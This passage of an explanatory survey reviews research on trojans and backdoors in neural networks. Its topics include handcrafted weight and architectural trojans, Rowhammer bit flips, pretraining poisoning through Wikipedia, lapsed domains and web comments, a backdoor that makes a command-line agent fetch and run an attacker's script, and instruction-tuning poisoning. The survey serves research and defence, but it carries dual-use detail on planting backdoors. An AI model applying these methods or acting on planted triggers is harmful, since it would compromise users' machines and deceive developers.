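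The fourth step protects the trojan from fine-tuning. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, s + b), where s is the weighted sum of its inputs and b is the bias. Suppose s is about 2 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones. With b = −2, the neuron outputs about 0 on clean inputs and 8 on triggered ones. While the output is zero, small changes to the incoming weights don't affect the loss, so fine-tuning on clean data produces no gradient to change them.

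Convolutional layers use small grids of weights called filters, each of which responds most strongly to a pattern that resembles it. The attacker replaces one to three filters in the first layer with copies of the trigger. In each later layer, the attacker adds filters that match the differences the trigger has caused so far. Many filters are expendable, and Hong and colleagues could alter about 90% of them individually while losing less than 5% accuracy. For harder tasks, they also optimised the trigger to suit the network.

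The table gives the range of results across different triggers.

| Network and task | Original accuracy | Accuracy with trojan | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 97% | 94–95% | 100% |
| Fully connected, house numbers | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% |
| Convolutional, house numbers | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 96–100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
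| Inception-ResNet, faces | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The attacks used 50 to 250 samples. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, handcrafting reached 100% success with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. But the 2018 retraining attack on finished models used no real samples of the victim's data, so handcrafting doesn't need the least data. Its main advantages are speed (it took between a few minutes and an hour) and direct control over which weights change.

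Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned the trojaned models for five passes through the entire test set. The handcrafted trojans still worked on 88% to 100% of triggered images, and they did at least as well as trojans installed by poisoning in 11 of 12 comparisons. Results were mixed for fine-pruning, which removes filters inactive on clean images before fine-tuning. When the defender accepted an accuracy loss of 5%, handcrafted trojans did better than poisoned ones on house numbers (89% to 96% success, against 69% to 80%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (81% to 90%, against 93% to 98%). Hong and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for long enough would remove any trojan of this kind, because it eventually amounts to training a new model.

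### Adding a second network

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) built the kind of trigger-detecting second network that Gu and colleagues had described. Their network, TrojanNet, has 32 neurons and takes only a fixed patch of 4 × 4 pixels as input. Each trigger is a pattern of 5 black and 11 white pixels. There are 16! ÷ (5! × 11!) = 4,368 such patterns, enough to give every class in a large classifier its own trigger.

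The attacker doesn't need the training data and doesn't change the victim's weights. Tang and colleagues call the attack "training-free", but that applies only to the victim's network. The attacker still has to train the module once, on the trigger patterns and on many other patches, for which it must output only zeros. Inserting it into a network then takes a few seconds.

A final layer combines the outputs of the two networks:

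y = softmax((α y_trojan + (1 − α) y_original) / τ)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities without changing their order. The experiments used α = 0.7 and τ = 0.1. On a clean image, y_trojan is zero, so the original network determines the order of the classes. When the trigger is present, the target class scores at least 0.7 before division by τ and every other class scores at most 0.3, so the target class always gets the highest probability.

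The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images in four image tasks, for every class, including all 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. The success rate of a *BadNets*-style attack on road signs fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight. However, a 100% success rate means less here than for poisoning, because the attacker has written the rule that makes the model output the target class, and the module only has to recognise small patterns that always appear in the same place.

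The formula also lowers the network's confidence on clean images. Suppose an ImageNet classifier is completely certain about a clean image, so y_original is 1 for one class and 0 for the other 999. With the published settings, the combined network gives that class a probability of e³ ÷ (e³ + 999), or about 2%. The prediction is still right, so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the change, but anyone who looked at the confidence scores would see that something was wrong.

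### One extra neuron

*LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) shrinks the addition to a single neuron, inserted just after the first convolutional layer. This took seven lines of code, in models whose code ran to between about 100 and 300 lines. The neuron reads one binary digit from each of 32 values that the layer produces. If all 32 digits match a secret key, it adds a signal to the layer's output that leads the later layers to predict the target class.

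The neuron almost never fires by accident. If each digit of the key is random, a clean image matches an N-digit key with probability 2⁻ᴺ. For 8 digits this is about 39 in 10,000, and the measured rates were between 36.9 and 39.5 in 10,000. For 32 digits it is about one in 4.3 billion, and no accidental matches occurred in the experiments.

To install the trojan, the attacker freezes the rest of the network and trains only the new neuron. An attacker with the original training data used 50 to 70 altered images, while an attacker with only the model typically used 200 images of random noise. Both versions succeeded on 100% of triggered images in every image classifier tested, including vision transformers, and clean accuracy didn't change. The attack was weaker on speech recognition, where it changed the intended word 73.9% of the time on one dataset and 75.4% on another. Liu, Li and colleagues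 attribute this to having trained the neuron less thoroughly on that network.

### What would an inspection of the architecture find?

TrojanNet would be fairly easy to spot, because a diagram of the network would show a separate path from the input to the final layer, and the code would show a step that extracts one small patch of the image. A classifier without a trojan rarely needs either. Liu, Li and colleagues rate TrojanNet as detectable by manually checking the code or looking at the diagram.

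The paper's own neuron is harder to notice because it rejoins the network after the first layer, and many legitimate networks have branches like this. The added code uses only standard functions, but one line selects positions in the layer's output with unexplained numbers, which a reviewer of the paper said might raise suspicion. The numbers can be moved into the weights, though this makes the model slightly larger. Seven machine-learning practitioners who saw the code said it looked normal, but that is too few people to show how a careful audit would go, and the paper avoids strong claims on this point. Someone with a trusted copy of the original code could immediately find the extra lines by comparing the two files.

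Many users don't manually inspect the code of models they get from third parties. In a survey of 400 people by Liu, Li and colleagues, 54.8% of security researchers said they did, compared with 44.6% of machine-learning researchers, 21.8% of practitioners and 19.4% of students. These figures are self-reported, and the true rates may well be lower.

The single neuron still works after a victim retrains only the last layers, although the trigger leads to a different class if the set of classes is new. Retraining that changes the first layer disables it, because the old trigger images no longer produce the right digits. Full retraining is therefore an effective defence, but it can reduce accuracy. When the researchers retrained ImageNet classifiers on 35,000 images, accuracy fell by 3% to 15%.

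### Trojans that survive complete retraining

Full retraining does not remove a trojan if the architecture can recognise the trigger without relying on learned weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this with three trojaned versions of the same image classifier, one made by poisoning, one handcrafted and one with an altered architecture. All three trojans initially worked more than 90% of the time. The defender then erased all the weights and trained each network from scratch on a face dataset.

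Retraining completely removed the poisoned and handcrafted trojans. In the network with the altered architecture, the trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing, and made the network identify every face as Will Smith. Accuracy on clean faces was modestly lower than normal. The attacker played no part in the retraining, so presumably could not have chosen Will Smith in advance. This trojan is therefore better suited to causing errors than to impersonating a particular person.

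This attack assumes that the victim keeps the architecture but replaces everything else, which is plausible for a developer who downloads model code and trains it on private data. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no mainstream benchmark includes detailed annotations of malicious structures, which makes defences hard to compare.

### Flipping bits in memory

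The attacks described so far change a model before the victim runs it. Other attacks alter the copy in memory while the model is running. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, which leaks away and needs regular refreshing. Rowhammer accesses some rows of memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge before the next refresh, and their bits flip. The attacker can do this from a program on the same machine, without touching the hardware.

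The number of flips needed depends partly on how the model stores its weights. In the common 32-bit format, some bits hold an exponent, and flipping one of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by between 2 and 2¹²⁸. Models with 8-bit weights are harder to attack this way. There, a weight is

W = (−128 b₇ + 64 b₆ + … + 2 b₁ + b₀) × Δ

where each b is one bit and Δ is a fixed scale, so one flip can change the weight by at most 128Δ.

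Early attacks assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them, TBT and ProFlip, needed 84 and 12 flips for a small CIFAR-10 classifier. OneFlip (2025) needed only one, in a model with 32-bit weights. But on real chips only some cells are vulnerable, their positions differ from chip to chip, and hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't intend to change.

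OneFlip needs only one bit flip in principle, but hammering the memory causes others. When Roy and colleagues retested the attack on three memory modules, these unintended flips reduced a larger CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, a drop that a user would soon notice. Attack success was 70.1% to 85.6%.

In their own attack, the attacker first maps which bits on the memory chip flip reliably, then searches for an arrangement of the model's weights in memory in which all the flips together create a trojan. The attacker needs full knowledge of the weights, a program on the victim's machine, time to map the memory and some control over where the weights end up. With 8-bit weights, the attack caused 70 to 86 flips in the small network and 201 to 434 in the larger one. Attack success was close to 90% on all three modules, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%.

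Much of that success comes from the trigger alone, an optimised patch of 10 × 10 pixels that covers about a tenth of the image. With no flipped bits, the patch is an ordinary adversarial attack on an unmodified model, and it pushed 49% of images into the target class in the small network with 32-bit weights and 62% in the 8-bit version. Flipping bits raised these rates to 90% and 95% on one of the modules.

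A weaker attacker may know only part of the model. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *Tossing in the Dark* (2024), consider a service that combines a public encoder, which turns images into features, with a private part that makes the final decision. The attacker can read and flip bits only in the encoder. To learn about the private part, the attacker sends the service images, records the predicted labels and trains a surrogate. This requires a small dataset similar to the service's training data. The attack then alternates between improving the trigger and choosing bits to flip. On average it needed 48 flips, succeeded on 89.9% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

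The most recent attack, from November 2026, works on models that run on a graphics processor. In many laptops and small devices, the graphics processor shares memory with the main processor. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) ran a program on the main processor that flipped bits in the model's weights, and the graphics processor then used the damaged weights. They chose which bits to flip with the same method as *ROBBIN*.

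| Network on CIFAR-10 | Bit flips | Original accuracy | Clean accuracy with trojan | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

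Clean accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 11 points in the worst case, a larger drop than most of the attacks on stored models cause. The attacker must also be able to pause the victim's program twice, once to rearrange the weights in memory and once to flip the bits. On Linux, which the experiments used, an ordinary program can't normally pause one that belongs to another user, so sharing a machine with the victim isn't enough. The tests covered only one type of Intel processor.

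Researchers have also flipped bits in language models. The targeted attack in *TFL* (2026) allowed at most 50 flips, and its main experiments changed only the last layer.

The flips change only the copy in memory, so the trojan disappears when the victim reloads the model, and an auditor who loads a fresh copy from disk will find a clean model. It works better to check the weights in memory. Wang, Roy and Fei detected the attack by hashing the weights just before the model started running and comparing the hash with the correct value. The check took between 2.4 and 206 milliseconds on the three 8-bit models, but it runs only once, so it would miss bits flipped later. Another defence is to keep weights out of vulnerable memory, but between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory was vulnerable on the three modules that Roy and colleagues tested.

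### Controlling a model through its inputs

BADAAS, the attack in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, makes a clean classifier do a second task. The attacker can only submit images and read the outputs; they can't interfere with training, look inside the model or watch how other people use it. They look for a mask, a fixed set of changes to different regions of an image, that makes the model give one label to one group of images and another label to a second group.

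A genetic algorithm finds the mask. It starts with random masks, keeps the ones that separate the two groups best, and combines and mutates them over hundreds of generations. In the first test, the attacker wanted a classifier of handwritten digits to distinguish the letters A and B. With the best mask, the classifier labelled most As as 4 and most Bs as 8. Reading 4 as A and 8 as B gave the right answer for 96.5% of 2,000 test images.

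The second victim was a public model that detects unsuitable images, such as pornography. The attacker used it to sort photographs of faces. It was 73% to 86% accurate at telling black people from white people, but only 64% to 66% accurate at identifying gender and whether someone was over 25, where guessing would score 50%. Combining three masks raised the best results to 87% for race, 69% for gender and 68% for age. Finding one mask took about five hours and up to 26 million queries.

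The attack needs more access than the paper's description, "fully black-box", suggests. The search scores each mask by the model's confidence in particular labels, so a service that returned only the top label would not provide enough information. The search also uses saliency maps, which show which pixels most affect the model's decision. The method the paper cites for making these maps computes gradients through the network, which normally requires the weights. An attacker can get the weights of a downloadable model but not those of a private service.

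BADAAS misuses a clean model, so it isn't a trojan in the usual sense, but the paper argues that it "activates" a backdoor that already exists as a bias. The second test provides some evidence of bias, since the masks linked white faces with the "unsuitable" label in all 12 runs, but the paper says this isn't enough to prove that the model is biased. The argument doesn't fit the digit classifier well, because that model has no demographic bias and the attack probably works because an A looks a bit like a 4 and a B like an 8.

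A better comparison is adversarial reprogramming, an older attack that adds a fixed pattern to every input to make a classifier perform a different task. BADAAS works on the same principle but uses simpler patterns and searches for them differently. The harm also differs from that of a trojan, which makes the model give wrong answers to people who rely on it. Here the attacker supplies the images and is the only one who uses the answers, while the model's owner loses computing time and may be blamed for a demographic classifier they never built.

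### Knowledge, access, traces and persistence

| What the attacker changes | Knowledge | Access | Traces | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | all weights, plus 50 to 250 samples | the model before delivery | unusual weights in a normal architecture | survived brief fine-tuning, but not retraining from scratch |
| Structure | the architecture, and for the single neuron also the first layer's weights | the model's code | extra code or connections | the single neuron survives retraining of the last layers; an architectural trojan survives full retraining |
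| Bits in memory | all weights or those of a public part, and a map of vulnerable memory | a program on the victim's machine | altered weights in memory, with a clean file on disk | until the victim reloads the model |
| Inputs only | confidence scores and saliency maps | queries to the model | none in the model, but millions of similar queries | probably until the owner replaces the model |

No single check covers all four. Comparing a downloaded model with the publisher's original exposes edited weights and extra code, unless the publisher is the attacker. Hong and colleagues doubt that any automatic tool could find every trojan an attacker might write into the weights, just as no tool finds every malicious function in ordinary software. They suggest that outside trainers instead supply a cryptographic proof that they trained the model as agreed, but in 2022 nobody could produce and check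 such proofs efficiently.

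## How much web text must an attacker poison to trojan a language model?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer tunes the model on smaller, more carefully chosen data to make it an assistant or an agent (a system that can take actions, such as running commands). Since anyone can publish text on the web, an attacker might be able to plant a trojan during pretraining without knowing anything about the architecture or training settings. But the developer might not collect the attacker's text, and the trojan also has to survive post-training.

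### Getting text into the corpus

Most earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to do it. One exploits lapsed web domains. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain on the list controls the images that later users download from it, but not their captions. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images.

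The other way exploits the timing of Wikipedia's official snapshots, which come out twice a month and supply text for many training corpora. The snapshot software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before its turn. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps any edit that was live when the software copied the article.

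Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker could poison about 0.28% of that corpus this way (the paper gives 0.27%). The share depends heavily on the corpus. In Dolma 3, a later corpus for the same family of models, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents, and the same calculation gives 0.004%.

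Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the domain attack on two image datasets and found none.

Wikipedia and lapsed domains cover only a small part of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a much more widely available route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with their own text. They then ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is

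P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Filters account for most of the poisoned text lost after posting, because they remove pages that look like spam, aren't in English or score badly for quality.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts. However, fewer than a quarter of those pages had a form that worked without an account, and the sites' spam protection might block many posts.

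Some other routes, such as advertising, fail completely. Advertisers can put content on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots, because the slots are empty until a browser runs the page's code. When they ran the code on 10,000 pages, the advertisers' text still didn't appear where a text extractor could read it.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In one test, random gibberish survived in 1.2% of poisoned documents, while claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove most trojans that rely on strange-looking text, but far fewer false claims in fluent English.

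### A share of the corpus or a number of documents?

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, usually 0.1%. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Three of their attacks were trojans, in which the trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its possibly confidential prompt, or comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and made the model favour a product or a false claim.

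All the attacks except the harmful-request trojan still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish trojan was the most reliable. It worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned.

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training text, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. Their experiments therefore couldn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of text poisoned or only on the amount.

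Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double their usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

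Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The payload was again gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The trojan worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but it failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues tested nothing in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but Souly and colleagues suggest that their ability to learn from fewer examples may compensate.

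The two papers' results agree fairly well if we count the poison in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a million poisoned tokens were enough for the gibberish trojan, but 100,000 had no clear effect. In the later experiments, 420,000 were enough and about 168,000 (100 documents) were not.

### Another payload, and later clean training

Souly and colleagues also tried a trojan that makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they took a copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5% by changing both how many batches (the groups of examples processed in each training step) contained poison and how much of each such batch was poison.

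The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Concentrating the poison in a few batches made it less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the trojan.

The amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Souly and colleagues added batches made entirely of poison to copies of the model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. Four batches of 1,024 examples gave a high success rate in every case. That is about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Concentrating the poison probably raised the number, but the experiment still shows that the number can be very different for another payload or training method. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the number barely changes with the size of the corpus.

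Clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened the trojan. How fast it weakened depended on how the poison had been spread across batches, but Souly and colleagues couldn't explain this pattern from the three mixtures they compared. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes also reacted to strings that resembled the trigger. Further clean training largely corrected this, which would help the attacker by making the trojan harder to find by accident.

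Training aimed at the payload was much more effective. Souly and colleagues simulated post-training by teaching the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the trojan's success rate fell almost to zero. This is an easy case for a defender because the training examples directly opposed the payload. A developer who doesn't know the payload might not have suitable examples.

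### The same pattern in fine-tuning

An attacker who can add examples to the post-training data has better access than someone who only publishes web pages. Other researchers have also attacked this stage, and Souly and colleagues included it to test whether the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

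Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. If n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples, the results roughly fit

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the k needed for any success rate by only three or four. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

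The attack also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The language-switching trojan succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. Lowering OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number from 20 to 90. As with the face recognisers, an attacker who can't see the victim's system can't tell in advance how many examples will be enough.

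The order of the examples mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

### Making an agent run the attacker's command

A trojan in an agent could take over the user's computer, which would do more harm than outputting gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a payload that makes an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change the script, and so the trojan's effect, at any time after the model is trained. As in the earlier work, the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus and doesn't know the architecture or the post-training method.

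They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. They then used only clean data to post-train each model as a command-line agent, in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

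The experiments compared two types of poisoned document. Demonstrations imitate conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the attacker's command. Declarations use ordinary prose formats to state the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. Declarations worked much better, possibly because clean post-training replaces response habits more easily than it corrects false beliefs. They are also harder to filter out because they don't look like conversations with an AI.

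There were also two types of trigger. One is a rare string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other is an ordinary string that can occur without the attacker's help. For this type, Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the word "anthropic", which might well exist on computers at the AI company Anthropic.

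The table shows the results for declarations after all post-training, with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the payload, and Pass@1 is the share of all sampled answers that contain it. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
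|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model with the ordinary string. Demonstrations did far worse. On the largest model, they reached 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one.

Post-training did not remove the trojan. With declarations and the ordinary string, Pass@32 on the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It was only 30.2% before post-training, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. The trojan worked equally well on file paths that never appeared in the poison. On clean inputs, the poisoned models were about as capable as unpoisoned ones.

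Pass@32 can make a trojan look much more reliable than it is in any single use. If each answer independently has a probability p of containing the payload, the probability of seeing it at least once in k answers is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 10% and k = 32, this is 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%. So a trojan that fails nine times out of ten can still have a Pass@32 of 97%. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 better reflects the risk to a user whose agent encounters the trigger once.

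The trojan also works unevenly across prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per answer of producing the payload, Pass@32 would be about 44%. It was 10.5%, so the payload must appear fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the others. An attacker therefore can't count on eventual success by repeating an arbitrary prompt.

The large gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues tested them on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up a computer system, where downloading and running a script is a plausible response, while the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks such as listing files. Unpoisoned models never produced the payload, and poisoned models almost never did on ordinary command-line tasks without a trigger. But the published controls don't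 include the same set-up requests with a different file path, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the word "anthropic".

### Why 250 documents are not enough for every payload

Hu and colleagues report that a poisoning rate of 0.01% meant 50,000 documents in these experiments, so 0.1% meant about 500,000. They also trained models with fewer poisoned documents, one model per setting. The table gives their results for declarations with the rare string, after post-training.

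| Parameters | Corpus, tokens | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |

With 250 documents, Pass@32 was 0.0% in all five runs, which covered both triggers. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on about 1.4% of prompts. This was slightly more than with 50,000 documents, so differences this small are probably chance. The result is evidence that a trace of the trojan can survive, but this trojan was far less reliable than the gibberish trojan that Souly and colleagues installed with 250 documents.

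Part of the apparent conflict comes from counting documents rather than tokens. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' earlier experiments. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents therefore contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the amount of poison can't explain the difference in results, because the agent trojan barely worked with a similar number of tokens.

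The payload is a more likely explanation. A model can produce gibberish by departing from its normal predictions, but the agent has to reproduce an exact command and web address in an unfamiliar kind of conversation. Post-training may also matter, since Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish trojan before any post-training. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish trojan, planted with a million poisoned tokens, survived post-training.

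Hu and colleagues' results don't show a constant number for the agent trojan either. The same 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% on the middle model and less than 1% on the other two. If the share of poison matters, the trojan should work better on the middle model than on the largest, which had a bigger corpus, but the smallest model had the highest share and one of the lowest success rates. With one run per setting and such large differences between runs, the results rule out neither a constant number nor a constant share. Hu and colleagues tested the most successful combination, the ordinary string with the largest model, only with about 500,000 documents and with 250.

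Comments are also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiments. Graf and colleagues used comments averaging 37.5 words, so their estimate of the effort needed to place 250 documents doesn't show that 250 comments would install a trojan.

### Poison that never contains the payload

A developer who knew the trigger or payload could search the corpus for the documents described so far. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, developed a form of indirect poisoning that such a search would miss. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and kept this pair out of the corpus. The poison consisted of other text, optimised by gradient matching, as in the *Sleeper Agent* attack on image classifiers. The attacker looks for text x that maximises

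cos(∇L(secret pair), ∇L(x))

where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

The experiments used models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Given the secret prompt, the models ranked the secret response among their most likely predictions far more often than expected by chance. For the largest model, the probability of such a result without poisoning was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is very strong evidence that the poison had an effect, but it isn't an attack success rate, because a model doesn't always output a token it ranks highly. Bouaziz and colleagues mainly wanted to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained on their data, which requires only a statistical trace.

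The method also requires a better-informed attacker than the other pretraining attacks do. The attacker must know the model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and must train a similar model to compute the gradients. Poison made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, but Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test other tokenizers. The optimised text reads like a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. Hiding the payload is therefore of little use unless the attacker can also make the poison look like normal writing.

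### Unanswered questions about frontier models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The agent trojan was tested only up to 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, and nobody has published a test of whether a few hundred poisoned documents could trojan a model trained on that much text.

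For the agent trojan, the amount of text an attacker must poison depends greatly on whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. At the 0.13% inclusion rate for comments, the attacker would have to try about 38 billion pages. If about 500,000 documents were enough for a corpus of any size, the attacker would have to try about 380 million pages, which would still be a huge campaign and might well attract attention.

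Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as smaller ones, because success rose with size in their main experiments. But they trained those models on the same corpus, so the trend doesn't show what happens when the model and corpus grow together. Graf and colleagues found a different trend when they biased models towards one of two companies. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the bias was about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). Fine-tuning reduced it to 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 points in the largest. This attack had no trigger, so trojans may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models always retain more of what an attacker teaches them.

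The experiments also simplify how companies train models. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, so it never had to pass a crawler or a quality filter. Many developers now also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether their trojan would survive this stage. They also tested only a fixed command. A trojan that made a coding agent insert a different, subtle security flaw into each program might need much more poison, or might not survive post-training at all.

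## What does access to a language model's later training or released weights add?

Attackers who act after pretraining face less uncertainty than those who publish poisoned web pages. They may contribute post-training examples, judge a model's answers as paid annotators, or publish a model they have trained or edited themselves.

### Contributing instruction-tuning examples

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with an example answer. Developers often get these examples from outsiders, such as customers or volunteers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can't see the victim's weights but slips 50 to 500 examples into a much larger pool. The trigger is a name that occurs in ordinary text, "James Bond" in the main tests. The payload is a positive verdict on any text that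 mentions the name, whether the task is to judge a film review or to detect threats.

To decide which examples would teach this best, Wan and colleagues start from a much simpler model, a classifier that adds up a weight for each word. If the name occurs x times in a text and the text's total score is s (high for positive texts), then training on it with the label "positive" raises the name's weight in proportion to

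x ÷ (1 + eˢ)

So an example is most useful to the attacker if it repeats the name and otherwise looks negative. A text with three mentions and a score of −2 has about 22 times the effect of one with a single mention and a score of 2. The attacker uses a surrogate language model to score texts from existing datasets, then picks very negative ones for dirty-label poisoning and barely positive ones for clean-label poisoning.

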